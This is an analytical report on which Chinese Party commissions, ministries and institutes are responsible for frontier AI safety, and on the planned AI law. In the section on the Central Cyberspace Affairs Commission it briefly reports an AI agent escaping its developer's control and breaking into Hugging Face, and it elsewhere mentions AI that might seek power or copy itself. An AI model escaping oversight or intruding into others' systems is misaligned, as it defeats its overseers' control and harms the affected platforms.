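# Which Chinese agencies are responsible for frontier AI safety

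## What responsibility for frontier AI safety consists of in the Chinese system

Many Communist Party and government bodies govern artificial intelligence in China. Several of them help prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable systems, but no published text makes any one body responsible for the whole task. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates AI policy among the ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the police, the intelligence service and the foreign ministry have other responsibilities, and institutes and laboratories do much of the technical work.

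At an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the commission's innovation and high-technology department, called preventing AI risks the common responsibility of government departments, industry bodies, companies and the public (Zhou 2026, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*). Wang promised more coordination between departments but did not say which would lead. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 Asia Society briefing on the planned US–China talks about AI, concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

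### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and the word anquan

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks, or from loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it.

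The last two ideas appear in Chinese official documents. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), includes a commitment to study common norms for catastrophic AI risks and a principle on preventing loss of control. Frontier AI is less prominent in the binding rules. The CAC's main regulation on the subject, from 2023, applies to generative AI services offered to the public, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

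The Chinese word anquan (安全) is harder to translate. It covers both safety, which in English usually means that a system does not cause harm through accident or misuse, and security, which usually means protection against hostile actors, so the translator decides which of the two an English reader sees. The cover of Framework 3.0 uses both translations, with anquan as "Safety" in the document's English title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's English name.

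An agency with a mandate over one kind of *anquan* can therefore claim jurisdiction over AI *anquan*. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI governance in a CAC magazine. The summary line in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) uses *anquan* twice in one sentence, first for the national security system and then for the AI risks that better governance should defuse. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the dangers Chen listed included political rumours, foreign espionage, leaks of sensitive data, AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and changes in warfare. Only some of these are catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Chen also called for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, but China Daily's account does not specify which agency would run it.

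Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, says that for most of the past five years the CAC concentrated on "content security", meaning the political risks of what models produce. Over roughly the last two years, it and its subordinate bodies have widened their work to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harms and agents. The CAC was therefore already responsible for AI anquan in 2023, when it had little to do with catastrophic risk, so describing an agency as responsible for AI anquan does not show which harms it works on.

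### The kinds of Party and state body

The Party and the state have separate hierarchies, and the Party's ranks higher. Sheehan explains that the Party exercises power over state organisations either through direct reporting lines or through the Party committees inside them. An account of responsibility for AI safety needs to cover only five kinds of body.

| Kind of body | What it does | Examples in AI |
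|---|---|---|
| Party commission | A committee of senior leaders that sets policy in a field and stands above the ministries | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission; Central Science and Technology Commission |
| Office of a Party commission | Handles the commission's daily work, usually from inside an agency that also has state duties | CAC for the first commission above; MOST for the second |
| State Council | China's cabinet; issues the largest national plans | Author of the 2017 AI development plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy |
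| Ministry under the State Council | Writes rules, spends money, enforces | NDRC; MIIT; Ministry of Public Security |
| Attached institute or technical committee | Drafts standards, runs tests, advises | TC260 and the emergency response centre CNCERT, both in the CAC's orbit; the research institute CAICT, under MIIT |

The agencies' names can mislead. The NDRC has "commission" in its title but is a state ministry, not a Party commission. The CAC is one organisation with two names, so a document or news report that uses both is referring to a single agency. US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021), a short profile of the agency, gives the state name first and the Party name second. Broadly, the organisation uses the state name when it regulates companies and the Party name when it acts for the Central Cyberspace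 Affairs Commission.

Sheehan notes that almost all of China's AI regulations come from the CAC, the NDRC and the ministries. The bodies above them give political direction and approval but seldom go into regulatory detail. The lower rows of the table are therefore the place to start for what a rule requires, and the top rows for who could change the policy.

### How to read responsibility from a document

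Much of what outsiders know about how responsibility is divided comes from official texts, and the type of text limits what its issuer can demand.

- A law comes from the National People's Congress, the legislature, or from its Standing Committee, and the president promulgates it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes a typical case: on 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee voted, and Xi Jinping signed the orders that brought the new laws out. China has no dedicated national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that same week, though the NDRC has promised faster work on one.
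- A departmental rule, often under the title "measures", comes from one or more ministries or agencies and binds companies. The 2023 measures on generative AI are of this type. The Legislation Law does not let a department add to the duties of citizens or companies in this way unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order supplies the basis.
- An opinion (意见) sets policy and hands out tasks within the government. The State Council's General Office recently issued one on AI and employment, which Zhu (2026), in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措*, summarises. Officials have to act on an opinion, but a regulator cannot fine a company for breaching it.
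- A standard contains technical requirements or test methods. Most Chinese standards are recommendations. They acquire force when a law or rule refers to them, or when a regulator uses them to decide whether a product passes.
- A guideline or framework is advice. Companies may still follow it closely, since it can indicate what later standards will require.

When several bodies issue a text together, the lead agency normally comes first. Calero's study of five Chinese AI governance documents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists the issuers of a 2016 plan for the AI industry as the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC, in that order. The CAC has been the lead author of the regulations of recent years, and since mid-2023, according to Sheehan, the NDRC has been listed second on the important ones. The change is partly due to subject matter, since the 2016 plan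 promoted an industry and the later texts regulate services. But the NDRC had only a limited role in AI policy before 2023, and its position directly behind the CAC is one of the few public signs of the coordinating job it has since acquired.

Responsibility also depends on who has to carry out the text. Calero found that the older plans set ambitious goals but were vague about who was responsible, while the 2023 measures list departments for internet information, reform and development, education, science and technology, industry, public security, broadcasting, and the press. The list is more specific, but it puts none of these eight kinds of department in overall charge. A draft AI law that a group of scholars published in March 2024 also leaves responsibility unclear, because many of its provisions assign tasks to "the State" without specifying an organ.

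Some texts also contain the phrase "under the guidance of" (在……指导下) with the name of a senior body. This is usually taken to mean that the senior body supervised the work and accepts the result but did not issue it. The phrase adds political weight but does not turn a guideline into a rule.

### An example: the release notice of Framework 3.0

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the short notice that announced the Framework on 14 September 2026, answers most of these questions in the lines that state who issued the Framework.

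TC260 issued the Framework at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, and the cover has only TC260's name. The Framework is guidance, because a standards committee cannot punish a company or take a model off the market. The notice contains no mention of a penalty, enforcing agency or effective date.

TC260 did the work "under the guidance of" the CAC, which the notice refers to by its state name. The committee drafted the document with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and other specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. Both of the named drafters are affiliated with the CAC. The notice does not name CNCERT, which the Asia Society describes as TC260's partner in issuing version 2.0 a year earlier, but CNCERT may well have been among the unnamed participants.

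The NDRC, MIIT and MOST do not appear in the notice, nor does any other ministry. The Framework is therefore good evidence of how the CAC and the bodies around it define AI risk, but weak evidence that the rest of the government has agreed to that definition.

CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published three days later, is a state television story on the website of China National Radio. It quotes an official of the same Data and Technology Support Centre but places the centre under the CAC's Party name, so a reader could easily mistake the one centre for two.

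Xinhua took the notice from the CAC's own WeChat account. The notice is therefore a reliable record of whom the CAC wished to credit, but it does not establish who wrote which part.

### What outsiders cannot see

Every ministry follows an internal plan of its functions, departments and staff numbers, known as the "three determinations" (三定). The leadership publishes only some of these plans, so outsiders often have to infer exactly where one agency's duties end and another's begin. Sheehan warns that turf wars are very hard for outsiders to follow and that parts of the guide are informed speculation. Some links in its charts represent purely formal control, while others represent actual control that has no formal basis. The leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and a body could likewise be responsible for frontier AI safety in practice without any public record of it.

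The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how the CAC took charge of all online content in August 2014 and then struggled to rein in better-resourced rivals, including the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security. Outsiders cannot say with confidence how far similar rivalries affect frontier AI today, because turf disputes tend to become visible long after they begin.

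An agency can take forceful action while revealing little about its reasoning. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes the CAC's first cybersecurity review, opened in July 2021 against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in New York. The CAC cited potential data and national security risks but did not specify them. Personnel changes can also come with little explanation. On 6 November 2026 the legislature removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology, and Xinhua's report of the vote gives no reason and names no successor.

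### A test of ownership

Formal titles do little to show who is responsible, so it helps to ask whether each body meets the same five conditions. The Asia Society argues that effective governance of frontier AI needs three of them, technical competence, national-security authority and access to top-level decisions, and that in China different actors hold them. A body also needs to be assigned the job and to be able to examine the models.

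- Mandate: does an official text give the body this task, or does the claim rest on its own statements or on what analysts have heard?
- Legal power: can it issue binding rules, demand information, or order a company to change or withdraw a model?
- Technical skill: can its own staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, or do they depend on outside institutes and on the company's account?
- Access to models: does it see a model before release, and on terms that allow a serious test?
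- Access to top leaders: can it get a warning to the people who could overrule a ministry or a large company?

The answers often differ for a single agency. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is one example. According to the Asia Society, it has agreements to evaluate models from the leading American developers and more testing expertise than any other part of the US government, but no legal power over whether a model goes on sale.

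How much each question matters also depends on the job. The policy jobs are setting the overall direction, coordinating the ministries and preparing the AI law, and writing down which risks count. The jobs closer to the companies are approving, restricting or stopping a model, setting tests and pledges for industry, and checking models for dangerous capabilities. The remaining jobs are connecting the expert institutions with one another, receiving reports when a system goes wrong and organising the response, and speaking for China abroad. A body that negotiates with foreign governments needs the leadership to listen to it, but it can rely on an institute for technical skill. A body that is supposed to stop a dangerous model needs legal power, and without access before release it will usually learn of the danger only once the public is already using the model.

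## Who sets the direction: the Party commissions and top leaders

The Communist Party's top leaders set the overall direction on AI risk through speeches, Central Committee documents and Party commissions. Three commissions could plausibly be responsible for this area: the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, chaired by Cai Qi; the Central Science and Technology Commission, chaired by Ding Xuexiang; and the Central National Security Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. All three leaders sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven-member top body. None of the commissions has publicly taken charge of catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

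### The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission

Xi used to chair this commission. Cai, the current chair, is also Xi's chief of staff. Sheehan, writing after the US–China summit of May 2026, calls this connection a "quite direct line to real power". The CAC serves as the commission's office. Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (June 2026) identifies Zhuang Rongwen as the head of the CAC.

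The commission publishes little about its meetings, so most of what outsiders can see comes from the office. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the office's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told a press conference for the annual cybersecurity week that AI currently poses five main kinds of security risk, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

The CAC's magazine gives a better idea of how the office thinks about frontier models. Its review of China's cybersecurity work, *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), opens with two incidents at OpenAI. In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the American platform for sharing models, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the agent was its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had escaped its control. In August OpenAI slowed some work on its Astra model because internal evaluations suggested that the model might reach the company's "critical"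 risk threshold. The review presents both as security problems facing AI development. The CAC therefore seems to treat loss of control as part of cybersecurity, which is the commission's field. Most of the review, however, is about protecting infrastructure and personal data and training cybersecurity staff.

### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The Party revived this commission in 2023 and put its office inside MOST. Yin Hejun, the science minister, became director of the office. Sheehan describes the change as a political elevation of science policy from a State Council ministry to a Party commission. The commission focuses mainly on national research strategy and the technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers. It matters for AI risk mainly because MOST can use it to advise the leadership on where AI is heading.

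The commission has a thinner public record on catastrophic risk than the CAC. Ding made his best-known remark on the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, comparing AI safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. He was speaking as a vice premier, not for the commission.

Ding's government post may matter more than the commission. As executive vice premier, Ding also oversees the NDRC, so he stands above MOST through the Party and above the NDRC through the State Council. This gives him unusually broad formal reach over AI policy, but not sole control. The NDRC also has close ties to He Lifeng, a vice premier who used to run it, and both He and Ding work under the premier, Li Qiang. Sheehan acknowledges not knowing what effect these overlapping ties have in practice.

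### The Central National Security Commission

The Party announced this commission in 2013. It has its own office and works largely in secret. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, is a separate body under the State Council, so its minister's statements are not statements by the commission.

The commission made its clearest public reference to AI on 30 May 2023, when a meeting chaired by Xi called for better governance of the security of network data and AI. The meeting also approved a document on a national system for monitoring security risks and giving early warning. Leaders have since discussed AI in much the same terms. This does not establish that the commission directs the work, and the pairing of AI with network data in 2023 suggested a concern with ordinary digital security more than frontier models.

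This commission has the broadest remit of the three. The Party's definition of national security includes biological threats, attacks on infrastructure and military uses of AI, while the other two commissions would each see only part of that range. It would be a natural place to send a warning about an extremely dangerous model. But Sheehan does not discuss it among the Chinese bodies that American officials might approach about AI, and no public evidence shows that it has staff who could judge such a warning.

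### How AI risk entered the leadership's texts

The leadership has talked about AI risk since at least 2018, in increasingly specific terms. The CAC magazine's review traces much of this history. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) also covers the April 2025 session, and Xinhua's report by Wang and Yang (2026), *习近平出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话*, covers the July 2026 speech.

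| Date | Occasion | Operative words on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Study and prevent potential risks; keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| November 2021 | Politburo meeting on the National Security Strategy for 2021–2025 | Improve governance of AI security faster, along with biological, network and data security |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum of the Central Committee | "Establish an AI safety supervision system" |
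| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction"; improve its regulation |
| October 2025 | Fourth Plenum, on the 15th Five-Year Plan | Coordinate development and security, as a principle for 2026–2030 |
| Early 2026 | Politburo study session | Prepare in advance for "technology going out of control" and other new risks |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Keep AI "always under human control" |

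The Third Plenum's decision is the most important of these on the question of who is responsible. A plenum is a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and its decisions guide government work for years. The sentence on AI is in the part about national security, close to passages on food and drug safety and biosecurity, so "security" would be as good a translation of *anquan* as "safety". The Chinese word for "system" is *zhidu* (制度), meaning a set of rules and procedures, so the plenum did not promise a new regulator.

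On 28 October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to include stronger monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks. The provision assigns this work to "the State" without naming an agency.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, treats AI as a national security matter as well as a technology to develop. Earlier plans focused mainly on development. According to state television's *从这场大会，读懂人工智能"时代之问"的中国答案* (2026), AI entered the 13th plan in 2016 and was one of seven frontier research fields in the 14th. The Party's recommendations for the 15th plan called for the full rollout of "AI+" and listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capacity. Economic and security ministries therefore both cite the plan in support of their work on AI.

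The leadership began using the phrase "loss of control" at a Politburo session in early 2026, though it referred to technology in general. Xi addressed AI more directly in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July. The second of his four proposals called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that he also said measures against loss of control had to improve as the technology advanced.

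Some of these ideas started below the top leadership. In September 2021, an expert committee under MOST issued AI ethics norms that included the same Chinese phrase about keeping AI always under human control. TC260's first Framework, in September 2024, went further and described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi's speech came almost two years after that, though he had asked for "controllable" AI in 2018, before either document. The leaders appear to have set a broad aim, left experts to work out what it might mean, and then adopted some of the experts' language.

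None of the passages in the table assigns the task to a particular body. The Shanghai speech addressed foreign leaders as well as Chinese officials, and its proposals were for all countries. Cai and Ding both attended, but as members of the leadership they would have had reason to be there anyway.

Later commentary has not filled the gap. Xinhua's article on the speech, published two days later, lists Chinese laws, rules and standards but doesn't name a lead agency. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wants departments to supervise AI jointly, consult regularly on risks and hold emergency drills. He also wants responsibility assigned to specific posts, but he divides the work only among government, companies, industry bodies and society, the same division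 that the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng gave in November. Because Zhang is a provincial scholar, the article is evidence of what the Party's newspaper will print more than of what the leadership has decided.

The 2024 decision does not name a lead agency for AI safety, but central Party documents often state a task in general terms, and the leadership divides the work afterwards. After the 2013 plenum, for example, the leadership approved a plan that distributed the main reforms among central departments. A similar plan for the 2024 decision may name a lead agency, but no published version is known.

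### What the state security minister asked for

Caixin's summary presents the article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 as a way of carrying out the national security part of the 15th Five-Year Plan. According to the Chinese text carried by the finance portal JRJ, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen named six threats:

- Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which threatens the political system.
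- AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malicious code, which endangers critical infrastructure.
- Foreign intelligence services can collect secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak data through foreign products and insecure open-source agents.
- Some countries use their lead in chips and models to hold back others.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions disrupt social governance, while laws lag behind.
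- AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The second threat is the most relevant to frontier AI. Chen named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automated and AI fights AI. Chen wrote that some states and organisations can already find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks. The sixth threat could also become catastrophic, but Chen discussed it in terms of battlefield advantage, not accidents or escalation.

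None of the six threats involves an AI system escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, which is a noticeable omission so soon after Xi's speech in Shanghai. The threats Chen chose are much closer to an intelligence service's usual work on subversion, espionage, hacking and foreign pressure, though the omission does not mean that the ministry dismisses the other risks.

Besides the monitoring platform, Chen asked for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, more research on chips and software, and specific laws on the development and use of AI. China Daily does not report that Chen asked for the ministry to lead any of this. The monitoring platform would suit the CAC or the police as well as an intelligence service. Stronger reviews might well add to the CAC's power, since it ran the cybersecurity review of DiDi.

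Chen has also written for the CAC's magazine before. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports a September 2025 article that criticised foreign efforts to hold back China's cyber industry. *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* (Liu) describes an earlier one that warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare". In April 2026 Chen wrote about balancing development with security for *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, in a piece translated as *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026). These earlier pieces make the September article on AI look less like a sudden bid for control of AI policy. It differs from them in being entirely about AI and in naming particular frontier models.

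The new article also follows the usual form for such texts. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen begins with eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI that officials must study. One of the instructions Chen quotes is to "improve systems and mechanisms for AI regulation". Chen presents the ministry as carrying out Xi's policy rather than claiming authority over other departments.

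Sheehan notes that the ministry takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities. This work could make it important in judging whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool, but would not make it responsible for the other catastrophic risks.

### Do the commissions own the issue?

One view is that the Party commissions are ultimately responsible for frontier AI safety, however the work is divided below them, because political power lies with the Party. In support of this view, the leadership revived the science commission in 2023, moved some of MOST's duties elsewhere and apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating job. Leaders who can reassign duties like this could also make one agency responsible for frontier AI safety, or settle a dispute between two that both wanted the job.

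On the other view, which is closer to Sheehan's account of how rules are made, the commissions set direction and leave models and technical requirements to others. No commission is publicly known to have tested a model, set a capability threshold or ordered a company to withdraw a product. A commission of senior politicians would need someone else to tell it whether a model was dangerous. The Asia Society makes a related point about the planned US–China talks, arguing that support from leaders achieves little unless agencies can evaluate models and follow through.

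The second view fits the public evidence better for the science and national security commissions. It fits the cyberspace commission less well, because the staff who prepare its work also run the CAC, China's main AI regulator. When the CAC tightens a rule, outsiders usually cannot tell whether Cai Qi asked for the change, approved it or heard about it later. The CAC can also take a problem to a Standing Committee member without going through another ministry, a route MIIT and the police do not have.

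The commissions do well on the ownership test for access to top leaders and authority over the agencies that hold legal powers, but poorly for technical skill and direct access to models, for which they depend on their offices and outside institutes. Their mandates are broad enough to include catastrophic AI risk, but no public document gives any of them that specific task. A published account of a commission meeting on frontier models, or of a commission overruling a ministry about such a model, would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

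## Who coordinates the ministries and prepares the AI law

China's leaders appear to have made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy in 2023, though they never announced it. NDRC officials regularly speak about the planned AI law, but no public document names the NDRC as the drafter. MOST, which led AI policy before 2020, now mainly advises the leadership and funds research.

### How the NDRC became the coordinator

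MOST was in charge of carrying out the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how MOST set up advisory committees and directed resources to research and applications, while the CAC played only a marginal role. The CAC then dominated AI policy during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. Before 2023, the NDRC contributed mainly to computing infrastructure, including the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project for data centres in inland provinces.

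The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when China's economy was already weak, showed Chinese leaders how far their companies lagged behind American ones. Sheehan writes that the leaders reconsidered how to balance controlling technology companies with encouraging them, and "apparently" asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments. On this account, they chose the NDRC to speed up development, and catastrophic risk had little to do with the choice.

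The best public evidence that the NDRC has the coordinating role is still that it signs regulations directly after the CAC. On the 2023 generative AI measures, it was listed ahead of five other ministries and agencies. Singer and Sheehan explain that officials judge influence partly by this order and partly by who coordinates a policy's implementation, since both affect budgets and careers. They also describe attempts to make departments assess how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. Such assessments would give the NDRC, as an economic planning ministry, grounds to object to another agency's rule.

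The generative AI measures became much milder between the CAC's draft of April 2023 and the version of July 2023. The draft would have required companies to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars criticised it in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the July version adopted many of their suggestions. The NDRC signed the milder text, which fits its supposed role, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the changes.

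A second piece of evidence is the "AI+" campaign. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme" because it did not divide the work among ministries. The State Council published a full plan the following month, and the NDRC now leads and coordinates its implementation. The campaign is the most openly acknowledged part of the NDRC's work on AI, but it concerns adoption much more than safety. On 17 July 2026 the NDRC also released an international cooperation plan with eight initiatives, one of which is collaboration on AI safety governance, according to LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026).

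Most of what is known about the day-to-day coordination is hearsay. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads an interagency working group, but could not confirm it. The Asia Society describes task forces that borrow staff from other ministries and from local development and reform commissions. It also mentions a reported leading group on the semiconductor industry, with an office at the NDRC and an AI section under Huang Ru, an NDRC vice-chair who specializes in microelectronics. Both accounts may refer to the same arrangement. The work the Asia Society describes concerns chips, computing power and supply chains, and neither account mentions a group that studies dangerous model capabilities.

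Some guides give the coordinating role to the CAC instead. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* describes it as the lead authority, which makes the rules and coordinates with other departments on AI governance. The two descriptions could both be right if the CAC coordinates departments on particular regulations while the NDRC tries to reconcile their wider policies. In that case, a company with a question about a rule would do best to start with the CAC. The NDRC would be a better contact for a foreign government that wants to discuss AI policy as a whole, as Sheehan also advises.

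On the ownership test, the NDRC does best on access to top leaders. Its head, Zheng Shanjie, is a protégé of Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also runs the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission. The NDRC also has considerable influence over public money. It does badly on technical skill. The Asia Society notes that it is not primarily a technical agency and concentrates on data centres and industrial policy. It could probably convene the ministries to discuss a dangerous model, but another body would have to establish that the model was dangerous, and the CAC would most likely have to take it off the market. The NDRC would also have to weigh any restriction against its job of spreading AI through the economy.

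### What MOST kept and what MIIT took over

MOST gave up some of its less central duties, such as research policy for agriculture, in the 2023 reorganisation that tied it to the Central Science and Technology Commission. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House office that advises the US president on science. Sheehan is unsure how close the parallel is, because MOST is more directly involved than OSTP in handing out research money.

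MOST now has little direct part in domestic AI regulation, and its advisory work matters more for frontier safety. If the leadership wants to know whether AI systems will soon be able to do most AI research themselves, for instance, MOST is the ministry with the clearest duty to answer. It can also influence how much safety research takes place, through the national projects it funds. Some language from its expert committees' early ethics principles reappeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, the set of proposals China put to other countries in October 2023.

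MOST also led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of research in sensitive fields, including AI. These reviews could matter for catastrophic risk because they can take place while a system is still a research project, whereas the CAC's generative AI measures apply only once a company offers a service to the public.

MIIT, however, took the lead on the final rule for AI. Sheehan dates the rule to 2025, but Yicai's *中国加紧筹建世界人工智能合作组织，密集开展政策部署* (2026) reports that MIIT and nine other departments issued it in March 2026, as trial measures on AI ethics "review and services". On 9 May MIIT announced a pilot programme in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI applications. An MIIT official described the measures as a way to maintain safety and support innovation.

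The government has not explained why it changed the lead ministry. The most likely reason is the 2023 reorganisation, which moved MOST towards strategy and away from supervising companies, whereas MIIT already worked with the AI industry daily. CMS still lists MOST as the overseer of national AI ethics guidelines, which is accurate for the older principles but not for the new reviews. It is not yet clear whether the reviews will cover dangerous capabilities. Reviewers who look mainly for bias or privacy problems could approve a project without asking whether the model might help someone build a weapon.

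### The state of the AI law

China has considered a comprehensive AI law for several years. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft, but the government postponed the law as its focus shifted to helping companies catch up. Instead, it gradually amended existing rules. The legal guide Chambers describes a move away from a standalone law and towards the "healthy development" of AI within existing legislation.

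The AI law project regained momentum in 2026, at least in official language. On 11 May the government published two legislative plans for the year. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity and supply chains. The Standing Committee's plan, which governs what the legislature debates, is more cautious. The AI law is not among the 15 bills it lists for further debate or the 19 it lists for a first reading. AI appears among the preparatory projects, alongside topics such as online abuse and farm support, which "relevant parties" should research and draft for debate "as circumstances permit".

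The plan does not say who the relevant parties are. Two bodies have spoken about the law most often:

- The Ministry of Justice is the State Council's legal department and leads the drafting of some bills itself. In March its minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Vice-minister Wu Zeng repeated the promise on 27 May and placed the law under the heading of scientific and technological innovation, together with a law on drones and other low-flying aircraft.
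- The NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, said on 22 May that research on AI legislation was under way. On 31 July another spokesperson, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for an "AI law" and to strengthen the monitoring of risks, as reported in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

The NDRC may be shaping the policy content, which the Ministry of Justice would then turn into a bill, but neither body has confirmed this.

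The most recent official statement came from the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng at the press conference on 3 November 2026. According to Caixin, Wang described two lines of work. The first is a "foundational and comprehensive" AI law that would draw on China's experience so far and provide the main structure of the legal system for AI. The second, which Wang presented as separate from the law, is legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of a system. Caixin's report does not mention frontier models, catastrophic risk or a competent authority.

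No official draft of the AI law is public, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars have published several drafts of their own, including one from Zhejiang University in October 2026, and they disagree about who should be in charge. A model law that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released in 2023 proposed a national AI office, whereas another scholars' draft, from March 2024, left responsibility unclear. These drafts do not bind the government, and they are better evidence of the options being discussed than of what the official drafters will do.

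Legal scholars also disagree about whether China is ready for such a law. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recommended legislating field by field first, then writing a unified law once the government has learned enough about the technology, its uses and how to regulate it. In the meantime, Zhi would move the systems for algorithm filing and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. That might do more for frontier safety in the near term than a general AI law, because regulators could then impose stronger duties and penalties.

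The Standing Committee's leadership approved the 2026 plan in principle in December 2025, so the 2027 plan may follow soon. If that plan lists the AI law for a first reading, a draft will probably appear during 2027. If the law stays among the preparatory projects, the current division of work will probably last at least another year.

### What the drafters could choose

Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, argued in the same interview that an AI law should focus on the overall framework, including who has the power to decide what, and by what procedure. This is probably the most important thing the law could settle for frontier risk, because a draft that gave a named body the power to stop a model would have very different effects from one that only made the same promises about safety.

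If the law created a single lead regulator, it would have a clear duty to act on evidence of danger. The law could also extend the regulator's power to models that a company has trained but not released, or uses only internally. The CAC is the obvious candidate because it already runs the filing system, but it was built around content control and would need to develop expertise in biology and loss of control over AI. A new agency could hire experts in those subjects from the start, but it would take years to build, and the ministries that stood to lose powers would have good reason to resist it.

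A coordinating office would be easier to create, because every ministry could keep its powers. It would be most useful when evidence was scattered, for example if a laboratory had worrying test results and the police knew of a criminal group trying to use the same model. But if the office could only call meetings, it couldn't stop anything, so the law would have to specify who decides when ministries disagree, and how quickly. The NDRC would be a natural host, but the office would then share the NDRC's conflict between promoting AI and restraining it.

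The drafters could also leave most of the work to sector regulators, such as those for medicine, finance and transport. Zhi supports legislating by field, arguing that uses of AI differ so much that a general law risks becoming a set of vague principles. This argument is persuasive for diagnostic tools and self-driving cars but weak for frontier models, which might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon before any hospital or bank has adopted them. A medical regulator would have no reason to examine such a model, so the risk would be left to the CAC's existing procedures.

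A mixed arrangement is more likely than any pure one. The Cybersecurity Law already gives the CAC overall responsibility for coordination, while MIIT, the police and other departments supervise within their own fields. An AI law on the same pattern would mostly confirm the present arrangement, unless it also gave one body the final decision on dangerous models.

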